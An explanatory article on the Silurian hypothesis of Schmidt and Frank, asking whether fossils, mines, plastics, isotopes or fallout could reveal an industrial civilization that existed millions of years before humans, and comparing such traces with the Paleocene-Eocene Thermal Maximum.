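# The Silurian Hypothesis: Could We Detect an Industrial Civilization That Existed Before Humans?

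## The question, and why fossils and ruins may not settle it

The Silurian hypothesis is the idea that an industrial civilization may have existed on Earth millions of years before humans. The name also refers to the question of whether geologists could detect such a civilization if it had existed. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, coined the name in a 2018 paper. Neither believes that such a civilization existed.

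The paper grew out of a 2017 conversation in Schmidt's office, where Frank had come to discuss his research into whether any advanced civilization, on any planet, would end up changing its climate. As Paddison recounts in *If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?*, a CNN report from July 2026, Frank mentioned in passing that there had of course been no other civilizations on Earth, and Schmidt interrupted to ask how he knew that. According to Scientific American's *Could an Industrial Prehuman Civilization Have Existed on Earth before Ours?*, Frank thought for a moment and asked in reply whether anyone could even tell. Schmidt had raised the question because he had spent his career pondering the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, or PETM, an abrupt global warming about 56 million years ago whose chemical traces look rather like those of today's fossil fuel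 burning.

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, define an industrial civilization as one with the ability "to harness external energy sources at global scales". A society with language, law and poetry would not meet this definition if it never developed industry, and purely ocean-based life probably would not meet it either. The period they consider runs from about 400 million years ago (Ma), when complex life was establishing itself on land, to about 4 Ma. Human industry has lasted roughly 300 years, less than a millionth of that span. The question is worth asking because something so brief could have happened before.

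The name comes from a 1970 episode of the British television series *Doctor Who*, in which an experimental nuclear reactor wakes a race of intelligent reptiles, the Silurians, from a long hibernation. The name is more a joke than a claim about dates, since the real Silurian period lasted from about 443 to 416 Ma, before plants and animals were well established on land, and so lies outside the window the paper studies. Schmidt and Frank write that they "strongly doubt" any earlier industrial civilization existed, and Frank told the University of Rochester in *We think we're the first advanced earthlings* that he and Schmidt had seen no evidence of one.

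### How mud becomes a record

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and complex life has lived on land for roughly the last tenth of that time. Most of what geologists know about this period comes from sediment. Rivers and wind carry sand and mud to low places such as lake beds, deltas and the sea floor, where shells and dead plankton settle among the grains. New layers bury old ones, their weight squeezes out the water, and minerals cement the grains into rock. Each layer preserves some chemical traces of the time when it formed and, occasionally, a bone or a leaf.

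For a trace to reach a geologist, it has to end up on ground that is sinking, so that sediment covers it before weather and bacteria destroy it. Much later, uplift or drilling has to bring the rock back within reach, recently enough that erosion hasn't already removed it.

The record is also thin. Old deep-sea sediment built up at most a few centimetres per thousand years, so 300 years comes to about a centimetre of mud, which burrowing animals then stir.

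### The case that direct evidence would be missing

Schmidt and Frank begin with how much rock is available to examine. Physical evidence on land is plentiful for the Quaternary, roughly the last 2.5 million years, and traces of upright-walking human relatives go back further, to the footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania from about 3.7 million years ago. They therefore consider only civilizations that existed before about 4 million years ago. Evidence on land thins out quickly before the Quaternary. The oldest surviving large land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old, so none survives from the age of dinosaurs. Remains of older land are exposed in cliffs, mines and drill holes.

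As Earth's plates move, old ocean crust slides down into the planet's interior at their edges and takes its sediment with it. The oldest sediment still on the ocean floor dates from about 170 Ma. For more than half of the 400-million-year window, geologists therefore have no ocean floor to drill and must rely on marine rocks that formed on the continents or were pushed up onto them.

Cities cover little of the planet, but some published figures are percentages of Earth's whole surface and others of its land. Schmidt and Frank put urban areas at less than 1% of Earth's surface, while Scientific American, making the same point, printed "less than 3 percent" of the surface. *Human bioturbation, and the subterranean landscape of the Anthropocene*, by Zalasiewicz, Waters and Williams, gives about 3% of land, which is slightly under 1% of the globe and so agrees with Schmidt and Frank. Estimates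 also vary widely with the map used. *Mapping urban areas on a global scale*, by Potere, Schneider and colleagues (2009), compared the global maps then available and found urban totals from 0.27 to 3.52 million square kilometres, or 0.2% to 2.4% of the land. All of these totals are less than 1% of Earth's surface.

Whichever figure is used for urban area, the portion of any given ancient surface that geologists can examine is orders of magnitude smaller. Their samples could easily miss the 1% covered by cities.

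Fossilized bodies are no more reliable as evidence. Dinosaurs lived for about 180 million years, and collectors have found only a few thousand near-complete specimens. If the number is 3,000, that is one skeleton for every 60,000 years. Schmidt's rough estimate is higher, at one dinosaur fossil for every 10,000 years. At that rate, 100,000 years would yield about ten fossils from all the many species alive at the time, so a species that lasted only that long could easily leave none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that *Homo sapiens* might not have made it into the existing fossil record if it had lived then.

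*Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere*, by Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues, independently supports this conclusion. It estimates that about a billion animal species have come and gone in the past half-billion years, each lasting two to five million years on average. Palaeontologists have described about 300,000, fewer than one in a thousand. A species that lasted only a small fraction of the usual time is unlikely to be among them.

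However, an industrial species might be very numerous, which would give it more chances to leave fossils. Zalasiewicz and colleagues note that living humans together weigh more than twice as much as all the large land vertebrates that existed before civilization. Rates taken from dinosaurs probably understate the chances for an animal that common, although it would be that common only briefly. Even a skeleton would not settle much, because nobody can reliably infer intelligence from fossil bones, let alone the use of coal. Schmidt and Frank acknowledge that researchers could look for big-brained or highly social animals that might have been the ancestors of a civilization-building species, but they do not pursue this indirect approach.

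"The Silurian Hypothesis" uses the Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from about 205 BCE, to illustrate how rarely complex objects survive. Archaeologists know of nothing else like it until the Renaissance. If such objects are so scarce after two thousand years, the argument goes, there is little hope of finding any after fifty million. The comparison seems weak for an industrial society, because Greek craftsmen may have made very few such devices, while factories make things by the billion.

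### How long ruins and mines last

*Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (Wright, 2017) addressed the same problem shortly before Schmidt and Frank published. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, was mainly interested in whether an earlier species might have left something elsewhere in the solar system. He later called this work "a fluffy little paper". The paper's survival times are rough estimates for Earth's surface.

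| Trace | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Organic material open to decay | As little as weeks |
| Most exposed rock and metal | Centuries to millennia |
| The largest and most durable structures, such as the Great Pyramids | Tens of thousands of years at the very longest |
| Things sealed in tar, ice or dry caves | Tens of thousands of years |
| Mining scars and depleted ore | Perhaps millions of years |
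| Living creatures preserved as fossils or in amber | Hundreds of millions of years, in a few places |

Buildings, in other words, are close to useless as evidence on these timescales, and the holes people dig outlast whatever they put up.

Wright argued that humans have already made a distinct geological layer, and that a species with a similar effect would "probably have been noticed" if it had lived within the past few hundred million years. Five years later Wright was the lead author of *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), which credits Schmidt and Frank with a different view, that the human layer will remain obvious but after millions of years will contain little or no evidence that technology caused it. Schmidt and Frank themselves are more cautious. They say only that the chance of finding objects or bodies older than about 4 Ma is small, and they leave open whether plastics and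 other synthetic material might reveal an earlier civilization.

### Zalasiewicz's objection

Jan Zalasiewicz, a geologist and palaeontologist at the University of Leicester, has spent years studying what humans will leave in the rock. He told Paddison that the hypothesis is a wonderful idea, but that Schmidt and Frank underestimate both how much people have transformed the planet and how well fossilization preserves what happened. He concedes that dinosaurs might have sung arias, but says that smelting metal, building cities and throwing away plastic leave a clear footprint. He is comfortable ruling out a civilization like the present one, "energy-guzzling, manipulative, constructional, and producing waste in colossal quantities".

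On the first point, the share of land under cities looks like the wrong measure, because people have modified more than half of the land surface, according to an estimate cited in *Human bioturbation*. In *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere*, Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimate that everything humans have built, reworked and discarded weighs about 30 trillion tonnes, or more than 50 kilograms for every square metre of the planet. Some of that mass is weaker future evidence than the total suggests, because it consists of ploughed soil, pasture and sea floor scraped by trawlers. But towns and rural housing account for well over half of the total.

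The second point concerns technofossils, which *The technofossil record of humans* (Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues, 2014) defines as the preservable material remains of technology. *Discarded* (Gabbott and Zalasiewicz, 2025) describes what may happen to familiar rubbish in the far future. The main argument is that manufacturers try to make things that do not rot. Sarah Gabbott, also a palaeontologist at Leicester, told Hunt, for *These discarded objects will form humanity's lasting geological footprint, paleontologists say*, that most manufactured materials are more likely to be preserved than organic ones. People then bury huge quantities of them in dry, plastic-lined landfills, where conditions for fossilization are excellent.

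No one can test a material for ten million years, so the evidence for how long plastic and concrete last comes from similar natural materials. In Scientific American's *Future Paleontologists Will Understand Modern Humans through Our 'Technofossils'*, Gabbott points to green algae that make a polymer almost identical to polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags. The algal polymer appears unchanged in rocks 48 million years old. Gabbott also says that concrete is essentially limestone and shale, which last indefinitely. These comparisons are good reasons to expect durability, but they rely on materials that happened to survive, and Gabbott says nobody knows how long the manufactured versions will last.

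In 2018 Scientific American reported Zalasiewicz as saying that the chance of any great city remaining after tens of millions of years was vanishingly low. The apparent conflict with the later objection comes mostly from where a city stands and which part of it is meant. Manchester stands on rising ground and will wash into the sea as grit. New Orleans and Amsterdam stand on sinking crust, and Zalasiewicz told Hunt that their pilings and tunnels have a really good chance of surviving more or less intact under the rubble of their buildings.

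### One object, or billions

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two probabilities. Any particular phone has only a tiny chance of surviving for fifty million years, but it may be almost certain that at least one will.

Suppose a civilization makes *n* objects, and each has an independent chance *p* of lasting until today. The chance that none lasts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. For illustration, if there were ten billion objects and each had a one in a hundred million chance of lasting, a hundred would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be effectively zero.

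A surviving object still has to be found. Let *q* be the chance that it sits in rock somebody has examined and that the person recognized it. The chance that nobody has found anything is then about e^(−*npq*). If *q* is one in a hundred thousand, *npq* is 0.001, and there is a 99.9% chance that nobody has found anything, even though a hundred objects survive. If *p* rises to one in a thousand, as someone who expects landfills to preserve objects well might argue, ten million objects survive, *npq* is 100, and somebody should have found one long ago.

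So both camps can be reasoning correctly. Schmidt and Frank rely on *q* being small, and Zalasiewicz relies on *n* and *p* being large. Nobody has measured *p* for any manufactured object over millions of years.

Real objects also do not survive independently of one another. The contents of a landfill tend to survive or perish together, so the chance that something survives depends more on the number of good burial sites than on the number of bottles. Spreading objects out has limited benefit, because any one cliff would expose very few of them. There were about 6.8 billion mobile phone connections by 2014. One phone for each connection, scattered evenly over the globe, would give about 13 per square kilometre. A cliff shows only the edge of a layer, so a kilometre of cliff that exposed a strip one metre deep would contain, on average, about one-hundredth of a phone. In reality phones pile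 up in dumps, so most cliffs would contain even fewer and a few would contain a great many.

Zalasiewicz's objection is therefore strong against a civilization as populous and wasteful as ours, especially if it lived in the last 170 million years, when its litter could have settled on sea floor that still exists. The objection is much weaker against a civilization that made fewer durable things or lasted a shorter time. Such a civilization could still meet Schmidt and Frank's definition, which requires energy use on a global scale but sets no minimum amount of rubbish.

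### The coal is still there

Another argument against an earlier industrial civilization doesn't depend on fossils. Humans started their industrial revolution with coal and ore that lay near the surface, and an earlier civilization would presumably have already mined them.

The argument gets little attention in the scientific literature on the hypothesis, but a reader made it clearly in a comment on the blog post in which Schmidt announced the paper. The reader wrote that any civilization after ours will lack easily accessible iron, copper, tin, coal and oil. The Industrial Revolution, however, ran on coal from the Carboniferous period, more than 300 million years old, which suggests that no one had mined it before us. Another reader replied that the metals, at least, still exist. Humans have gathered them into scrapyards and cities at far higher purity than any natural ore, but the coal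 and oil they burned are gone.

The better reply is that coal near the surface today was not necessarily near the surface in the past. According to *Human bioturbation*, uplift and erosion rarely exceed a couple of millimetres a year, and rock a few kilometres down takes millions to tens of millions of years to come up. A seam that Victorian miners could reach with a pick may have been too deep to mine 60 million years ago, and the seams that were shallow then may since have eroded away or sunk. New deposits also form, so an earlier civilization and ours could each have had its own supply of easy coal, and we can infer little about theirs from ours. This argument is strong for a civilization that existed 100 million years ago but weak for one that existed 5 million years ago, since in slowly eroding country the same shallow seams would have been available to both that civilization and ours.

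A harder version of the objection is that some ancient mines would not have eroded. Zalasiewicz, Waters and Williams argue that deep workings have perhaps the best chance of long-term survival of anything humans make, with preservation often approaching 100% until the rock reaches the surface. In a worked-out coalfield, bands of broken rock would replace many of the coal seams, with nearly untouched strata between them. Wright's "perhaps millions of years" looks too short for deep mines on stable or sinking crust. It may be about right on rising ground, because most deep mines go down only a few hundred metres, and erosion at two millimetres a year would reach 300 metres in 150,000 years.

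No one has reported finding a coal seam that was mined before humans, and this is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the fact that coal remains. Miners and drillers have looked hardest in the places where an earlier industry would have dug, and Great Britain alone has about a million boreholes. The lack of such a find counts against an earlier coal-burning civilization on our scale, though it is hard to say by how much. A borehole through a collapsed seam brings up a short length of broken rock, which has natural explanations, and people drilling for coal were not looking for signs of earlier mining. The argument also doesn't apply to a civilization that ran on solar, hydro or geothermal power. Nor does it apply to the earliest part of the window, since Schmidt and Frank find enough fossil carbon for an industry like ours only from the Carboniferous onward.

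Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, propose checking for signs such as refined ore, the remains of large excavations and minerals that are unusually depleted for the area. They focus on the last 4 million years because they adopt Schmidt and Frank's limit for objects and bodies. If Zalasiewicz and colleagues are right about how long deep mines last, there is no reason to restrict the search to that period.

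## Chemical traces an industrial civilization would leave in sediment

A geologist has to look in the right spot to find mines, cities or landfills. Carbon dioxide and nuclear fallout spread around the planet, so a single core of mud from any ocean might contain traces of them, and *q* in the earlier calculation is no longer tiny. Schmidt and Frank concentrate on chemistry for this reason, although they accept that chemical traces are harder to interpret than objects.

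Schmidt and Frank list the changes that humans, the only known industrial civilization, have already made or will plausibly make in the next century, and ask which would still be measurable after millions of years. They set aside the possibility that a longer-lasting society would pollute less. The weakness of this method is that it relies on a single example. Another species might never invent plastic, and Schmidt and Frank say that nobody knows how typical the human path is. They think large-scale energy use is more likely to be universal than any particular product.

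### How thick the layer would be

In 300 years, about 0.9 cm of deep-sea mud would accumulate (at 3 cm per thousand years), which is much thinner than the layer that burrowing animals stir. *Reconstructing the Middle Paleozoic Sedimentary Mixed Layer*, a 2025 conference abstract, gives an average depth of 10 cm for the thoroughly mixed layer in modern oceans. *Global patterns of bioturbation intensity and mixed depth* (Teal, Bulling and colleagues, 2008) reports a lower mean of 5.75 cm from 791 measurements, with enormous variation and no good data for much of the world.

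In a simple model of this mixing, animals keep the top *L* centimetres evenly stirred while *h* centimetres of contaminated sediment settle. When the contamination stops, contaminated sediment makes up a fraction 1 − e^(−*h*/*L*) of the stirred mud. With *h* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, that is about 9%; with Teal's shallower depth, it is about 14%. Clean mud then dilutes it further over thousands of years. Three centuries of industry would therefore appear as a faint event with a fairly sudden start and a long, weak ending.

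Mixing weakens some markers more than others. If ocean chemistry returned to normal as soon as industry stopped, mixing would shrink a change of 1 part per thousand to less than 0.1 parts per thousand, close to the limit of what laboratories can reliably measure. But added carbon stays in the ocean for many thousands of years, so its trace would continue well above the centimetre of sediment deposited during the industrial period. A substance with no natural background is also easier to find, even when heavily diluted. Schmidt and Frank estimate a layer "a few cm thick", which seems reasonable for mud that animals have stirred, though its edges would be blurred.

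The record would be sharper where the bottom water lacks oxygen, because few animals burrow there. Fertilizer runoff is already enlarging such areas. Sediment mixing was also much shallower than today through at least the Silurian, according to the 2025 abstract. If it stayed shallow for a while afterwards, the oldest layers in the 400-million-year window might be less blurred than the younger ones.

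### Markers that nature also produces

| Marker | How it reaches the seabed | How long it lasts | Natural look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter carbon | In shells and organic matter | As long as the rock, if heat and fluids don't alter it | Methane release; magma heating organic-rich rock |
| Oxygen isotopes | In shells | Same as carbon | Any warming |
| Nitrogen isotopes | In organic matter | As long as enough organic matter survives | Ocean anoxic events |
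| Eroded soil and metals | Mostly in rivers | As long as the rock | Wetter climates, volcanoes, oxygen-poor water |
| Extinct and spreading species | As fossils | Hundreds of millions of years | Mass extinctions and migrations |
| Synthetic molecules | On sinking particles and in rivers | Centuries for some; otherwise unmeasured | None for many of them |
| Plastics | As sinking debris | Unmeasured beyond decades | Algal polymers, for polyethylene |
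| Plutonium-244 and curium-247 | As fallout | Tens to hundreds of millions of years | Debris from exploding or colliding stars |

Burning fossil fuels leaves a marker in the ratio of two carbon isotopes, carbon-13 and carbon-12, neither of which decays. Plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily, so fossil fuels, which are the remains of plants and plankton, contain proportionally less carbon-13. Since the mid-18th century, people have released more than half a trillion tonnes of carbon by burning coal, oil and gas. Schmidt and Frank estimate that this has lowered the carbon isotope ratio (δ13C) of the air and surface ocean by about 1‰, or one part per thousand. Foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures that build chalky shells, take in this lighter carbon and carry it to the seafloor when they die.

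The same shells also record temperature. Shells that grow in warmer water contain less oxygen-18, by about 0.2‰ per degree Celsius. The 1°C of warming that Schmidt and Frank count would lower it by 0.2‰, and the 5–7°C of the PETM by 1 to 1.4‰. Ice cores and stalactites also preserve temperature records, but they don't last long enough to be useful here. Shells record warming from any cause, so this marker cannot identify industry by itself.

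Most of the excess nitrogen comes from farming. The Haber-Bosch process converts nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer, and people also plant crops, such as beans, that fix nitrogen naturally. This has already changed nitrogen isotope ratios in sediment far from any city. Rivers carry the surplus to the coast, where it feeds microbes that use up oxygen, and the mud below becomes richer in organic matter. During the Cretaceous, large parts of the sea lost their oxygen in natural episodes called ocean anoxic events, which left a similar combination of black, organic-rich mud and shifted nitrogen isotopes.

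Ploughing and deforestation send more soil down rivers, although dams hold some of it back. The PETM also left extra clay in many places, which suggests faster erosion. Metals look more promising as evidence of industry. Human activity now moves more lead, chromium, antimony, rhenium, platinum-group metals, rare earths and gold than natural sources do. Schmidt and Frank also list the metals that rose during the PETM and the ocean anoxic events, including vanadium, zinc, molybdenum, nickel and cadmium. Only chromium is on both lists. However, the lists partly reflect which metals researchers chose to measure, so the absence of gold and antimony from the second list is weak evidence that they indicate industry. Rhenium also collects naturally in oxygen-poor mud, and asteroids deliver platinum-group metals.

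Changes in where species live and which ones survive also leave a marker. People have carried rats, mice and cats to islands and continents they could hardly have reached on their own, while many other species have died out. A distant geologist would probably lump these changes together with the loss of large mammals at the end of the last ice age, because the few thousand years between them would be too short to see in the record. The PETM is again a natural parallel, because 30–50% of bottom-dwelling foraminifera species went extinct and mammals spread across North America. A rat-like animal that appeared on every landmass at once, including remote islands, would be harder to explain naturally, but island sediments that old are scarce.

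### Synthetic molecules

Chemists make many compounds that living things do not, and some of them resist decay. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, last many hundreds of years in river mud. Standard chemistry tables list the carbon-chlorine bond as about as strong as the carbon-carbon bond, although Schmidt and Frank describe it as much stronger and attribute the persistence of such compounds to it. The carbon-fluorine bond, found in nonstick coatings, is exceptionally strong. National Geographic's *What the archaeologists of the future will discover about us* suggests that chemicals in these coatings may poison living things for millions of years.

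Schmidt and Frank know of no natural source for two fluorine gases, hexafluoroethane and sulphur hexafluoride. Sunlight high in the atmosphere eventually destroys them, but some of each gas dissolves in seawater. Schmidt and Frank found no studies of how long the gases last in ocean mud, and limited evidence suggests that microbes living without oxygen can break down related compounds.

Another possible test is to look for mirror-image molecules. Many molecules have two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living cells nearly always make only one form. Their amino acids are left-handed, and almost all their sugars are right-handed. Most methods of building such molecules from scratch produce both forms, so a mixture in ancient sediment might be evidence of industrial manufacturing.

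A mix of mirror-image amino acids in old sediment would not be reliable evidence of industrial synthesis, because after an organism dies, its amino acids slowly flip from one form to the other and are mixed within a few million years. Steroids are better candidates. A steroid has several asymmetric carbon atoms, and some of them cannot flip unless the molecule breaks, so a complete mirror image of a natural steroid would be very hard to explain by age. Synthetic steroids without natural counterparts are also widespread in rivers and lakes today.

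Whether synthetic chemicals would survive depends on how they are buried. Natural steroids and leaf waxes can last many millions of years, so this general type of molecule is durable enough, though nobody has measured how PCBs or fluorinated compounds behave over such periods. *Mineralization Controls Informative Biomarker Preservation Associated With Soft Part Fossilization* (2025) found fatty molecules in a fossil dropping where siderite, an iron carbonate, had sealed them in, but none in the fossil's phosphate mineral. A search for ancient synthetic chemicals should therefore probably begin with carbonate nodules that hardened soon after burial.

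### Plastics

Factories have made around nine billion tons of plastic since the 1950s, according to National Geographic. Sunlight causes most of the damage to plastic in the sea, but even floating pieces can sink once organisms grow on them, and plastic decays much more slowly in the dark. Schmidt and Frank judge that plastic has a high potential to survive for a very long time, but they leave the final outcome open.

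For *How long for plastics to decompose in the deep sea?*, Zhang and Peng (2022) collected 103 pieces of plastic from the floor of the South China Sea, at depths down to 3,997 metres. Most were polyethylene, and eighteen of those had pits the size and shape of bacteria. These eighteen pieces had lost between 1.08% and 13.72% of their material to the pits. Zhang and Peng assumed that the most damaged piece had been there for 40 years and concluded that such plastic would disappear in about 292 years.

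That number is uncertain. It comes from dividing 40 years by 0.1372, and the same calculation for the least damaged piece gives about 3,700 years. Nobody knows when either piece arrived. The samples were also thin films, 13 to 28 thousandths of a millimetre thick, and a solid block would last longer.

For *Bacterial community colonization with minimal alteration of plastics in suboxic sediments* (2026), Kefela, Li and colleagues buried squares of plastic in beakers of low-oxygen mud from a methane seep off California, kept them under flowing seawater, and dug them up at intervals over 180 days. Cellulose acetate, a plastic made from plant fibre, biodegraded. There was weak evidence of decay in ethylene vinyl alcohol, a barrier layer in food packaging, and none in PET, the plastic of drink bottles and polyester clothes. The result is more interesting because methane seeps contain microbes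 that already live on hydrocarbons. Still, 180 days is a very short test, and the study did not include polyethylene.

The two results are compatible, since one concerns plastic on the seabed and the other plastic inside the mud. This difference matters a great deal in the deep ocean, where burial is slow. In 292 years, less than a centimetre of sediment would cover a bag, and a particle might take more than 3,000 years to pass below the zone that animals stir. If Zhang and Peng are roughly right, thin polyethylene would often vanish before it was fully buried. Plastic would be more likely to survive where sediment arrives quickly, as it does off river mouths and in submarine canyons. *Microplastics are pervasively buried in the deep sea*, from the University of Leeds, describes plastic particles buried throughout the sediment of one such canyon.

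Deep burial could also destroy polyethylene. Gabbott uses an algal polymer as evidence that the plastic is durable, but heat a few kilometres down breaks that polymer's long molecules apart, producing petroleum, and would presumably break down polyethylene too. If the two are almost identical, a degraded film of polyethylene might also be mistaken for old algae. PET would be more distinctive. *A Geological Guide to Understand the Plasticene*, another 2025 conference abstract, proposes treating plastic like any other sediment, with its own cycle of erosion, sorting and burial. The framework is useful, but nobody has yet measured how fast a common plastic decays through the whole cycle.

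### Plutonium and curium

Radioactive isotopes are the only traces whose survival is simple to calculate. If *h* is the half-life, the fraction left after time *t* is N/N₀ = 2^(−*t*/*h*). Schmidt and Frank identify two isotopes with half-lives long enough to matter, plutonium-244 (80.8 million years) and curium-247 (about 15.6 million years). After 56 million years, the age of the PETM, 62% of the plutonium-244 and 8% of the curium-247 would remain. After 400 million years, about 3% of the plutonium would remain and practically none of the curium.

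Plutonium-239, the isotope ordinarily used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Fifty-six million years is more than 2,300 half-lives, and every atom would have decayed long before then.

Plutonium-244 is difficult to make. Armstrong, Brant and colleagues (2016), in *Anthropogenic plutonium-244 in the environment*, explain that an atom of plutonium-242 must absorb a neutron to become plutonium-243, then absorb another within hours, before it decays into americium. Only thermonuclear explosions and a few unusually intense reactors supply neutrons fast enough. A civilization could therefore run on ordinary nuclear power for centuries and leave almost no plutonium-244.

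Schmidt and Frank suggest that a nuclear war might leave enough plutonium to detect, and peacetime testing may already have done so. According to *Isotopic composition and source of plutonium in the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau frozen soils*, 543 atmospheric tests released about 11 petabecquerels of plutonium-239 and -240, which works out to roughly three tonnes of plutonium-239. Armstrong and colleagues give the fallout ratio as 5.7 atoms of plutonium-244 for every 100,000 of plutonium-239, so the tests scattered about 170 grams of plutonium-244. Spread evenly over the globe, this would be about 80,000 atoms per square centimetre, of which about 50,000 would remain after 56 million years.

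Existing instruments can detect those quantities. In *New limit of 244Pu on Earth points to rarity of actinide nucleosynthesis*, Wallner, Faestermann and colleagues (2015) examined a metal-rich crust that ships had collected from the Pacific floor in 1976. Their instrument detected about one in ten thousand of the atoms present. They counted 16 atoms of plutonium-244 from bomb tests in the top millimetre, but only two in all the older layers, which span almost 25 million years. Based on the study's sensitivity figures, the top layer held about 1,300 atoms per square centimetre, while the older layers had gained about 13 per million years, or 44 at most. A few decades of testing therefore left as much plutonium-244 as natural sources would deposit in 30 to 100 million years.

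The natural supply comes from space. *60Fe and 244Pu deposited on Earth constrain the r-process yields* (2021) reports a firm detection, after earlier hints, of about 180 atoms of interstellar plutonium-244 in Pacific crust from the last 10 million years. Schmidt and Frank name supernovae as the only natural source, but Wang, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *r-Process Radioisotopes from Near-Earth Supernovae and Kilonovae*, think a neutron-star collision is a likelier origin for these atoms. Curium-247 does not yet have a measured natural background for comparison. Koll, Fichter and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Progress on Interstellar Radionuclides on Earth and the Moon*, report that their search for the isotope in a 3.7-kilogram crust is almost finished.

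The main difficulty is distinguishing plutonium-244 made by bombs from plutonium-244 made by stars after a very long time. Today this is easy, because bomb plutonium also contains plutonium-239 to -242, while interstellar plutonium overlaps with influxes of iron-60. After 56 million years, all these accompanying isotopes would have decayed, including iron-60, which has a half-life of only 2.6 million years. A geologist would have to rely on the size of the plutonium-244 spike and on longer-lived isotopes. Wang and colleagues list two useful ones, iodine-129 (half-life 15.7 million years) and uranium-236 (23.4 million years), and propose using isotope ratios to distinguish kinds of stellar explosion. The same approach might separate stellar debris from fallout, though both isotopes have natural backgrounds on Earth.

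In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues checked clay from the end of the age of dinosaurs for plutonium-244, to test whether a supernova had caused the extinction. They found none. More than half of any original plutonium-244 would still have been in the 66-million-year-old clay, but their methods were much less sensitive than today's.

### The natural reactor at Oklo

Natural uranium contains almost exactly the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, 0.72%. In 1972 French analysts noticed that ore from Oklo, in the Franceville Basin of Gabon, had slightly less. Some of the uranium-235 had split in a chain reaction about two billion years earlier. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so it made up nearly 4% of natural uranium then, about the share in modern reactor fuel. Groundwater seeped into the rich ore and slowed the neutrons, so they split more atoms.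 The reaction paused when its heat drove the water off.

The rock at Oklo still contains products of nuclear fission, including neodymium with a characteristic isotope pattern. Chemists can therefore recognize nuclear waste after two billion years, five times the length of the period Schmidt and Frank consider. But the Oklo reactor formed naturally, so such traces alone would not prove that a civilization existed.

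Natural reactors like the one at Oklo are less likely to have formed in the period in question. By 400 million years ago, uranium-235 had fallen to about 1% of all uranium, probably too little for groundwater to sustain a reaction in impure ore. The remains of a reactor in rock 50 million years old would therefore be unlikely to be natural. But a reactor's waste, like a mine, sits in one place, so it would be hard to find.

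### Why markers for the 1950s fail

Geologists have argued for years over which marker should define the start of the Anthropocene. A working group proposed 1952, with plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests as the main signal and the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference point. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result later that month, so the Anthropocene is not an official epoch. Many opponents objected that people had been transforming the planet for thousands of years before 1952. The subcommission did not dispute the human impact on sediment.

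A good marker for the proposed start of the Anthropocene in 1952 has to be sudden, worldwide and easy to date to within a few years, but it doesn't have to last. The plutonium in the proposal was mostly plutonium-239, which will decay, and radiocarbon from the same nuclear tests will disappear even sooner. Air bubbles in polar ice record carbon dioxide very well, but only until the ice melts or flows into the sea. Another suggested marker was the exchange of crops and animals between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, but after millions of years nobody could separate it from the other changes around it.

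Plastic has the opposite problem, because it can move down into older sediment. *Downward migrating microplastics in lake sediments are a tricky indicator* (2024) found particles throughout lake cores from northeastern Europe, including in layers from the early 18th century, long before plastic existed. Rounder particles had moved deeper than fibres. *Diving into the Depths* found microplastics as far as 19 cm down in Norwegian coastal mud, in layers older than the 1930s. This movement is a serious defect in a marker for 1952. In deep-sea mud, a 19 cm shift would mean an error of about 6,000 years, which hardly matters for a layer that is 50 million years old.

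## Telling industry from natural warming in ancient rocks

Several of the longest-lasting traces of industry, including lighter carbon and signs of warming, also appear in rocks that formed long before humans. The closest match to the layer people are making now comes from the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM). As McInerney and Wing recount in *The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2011), James Kennett and Lowell Stott described the event in 1991 from foraminifera shells in a core drilled off Antarctica. A year later, other researchers found the same drop in the carbon isotope ratio in fossil mammal teeth and ancient soil nodules, so the change had also reached land.

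According to Schmidt and Frank, the planet warmed by 5–7°C and the carbon isotope ratio fell by more than 3‰. The carbon entered the air and ocean in perhaps less than 5,000 years. Metals spiked in the sediment, and 30–50% of bottom-dwelling foraminifera species died out. Schmidt and Frank compared these changes with those they expect from human industry and found that nearly all go in the same direction and are of similar size. Their human figures include projections to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, so the comparison assumes that industry keeps burning carbon for decades.

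### Where the PETM's carbon came from

Most recent explanations involve the North Atlantic Igneous Province, a vast outpouring of magma around the time Greenland and Europe pulled apart. (Schmidt and Frank call it North American.) Some of the magma pushed into organic-rich mud under the seabed and baked it, turning part of the organic matter into methane and carbon dioxide.

Volcanoes also emit mercury, so geologists treat mercury in sediment as a sign of eruptions. *Paleocene/Eocene carbon feedbacks triggered by volcanic activity* reports that mercury in two North Sea cores was high just before and early in the PETM, but low when the main carbon release began. The paper's explanation is that eruptions warmed the planet, and the warming released carbon from at least one other store.

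This timing also fits poorly with an industrial explanation. Burning coal emits mercury, so a coal-powered industry should have raised mercury and light carbon together. It should also have left soot. McInerney and Wing discuss a proposal that huge peat and coal fires caused the PETM, and note that researchers found no increase in combustion products in Atlantic or Pacific cores. Neither point rules out industry, since one that burned mostly gas would have emitted little mercury or soot.

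Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum*, studied a smaller carbon release that came at least tens of thousands of years before the main one. They sampled rocks in western China that formed in a shallow sea, and used a computer model to find what kind of carbon could have changed both the isotopes and the ocean's acidity. The best match was carbon from sediment baked by magma, possibly with some methane made by microbes.

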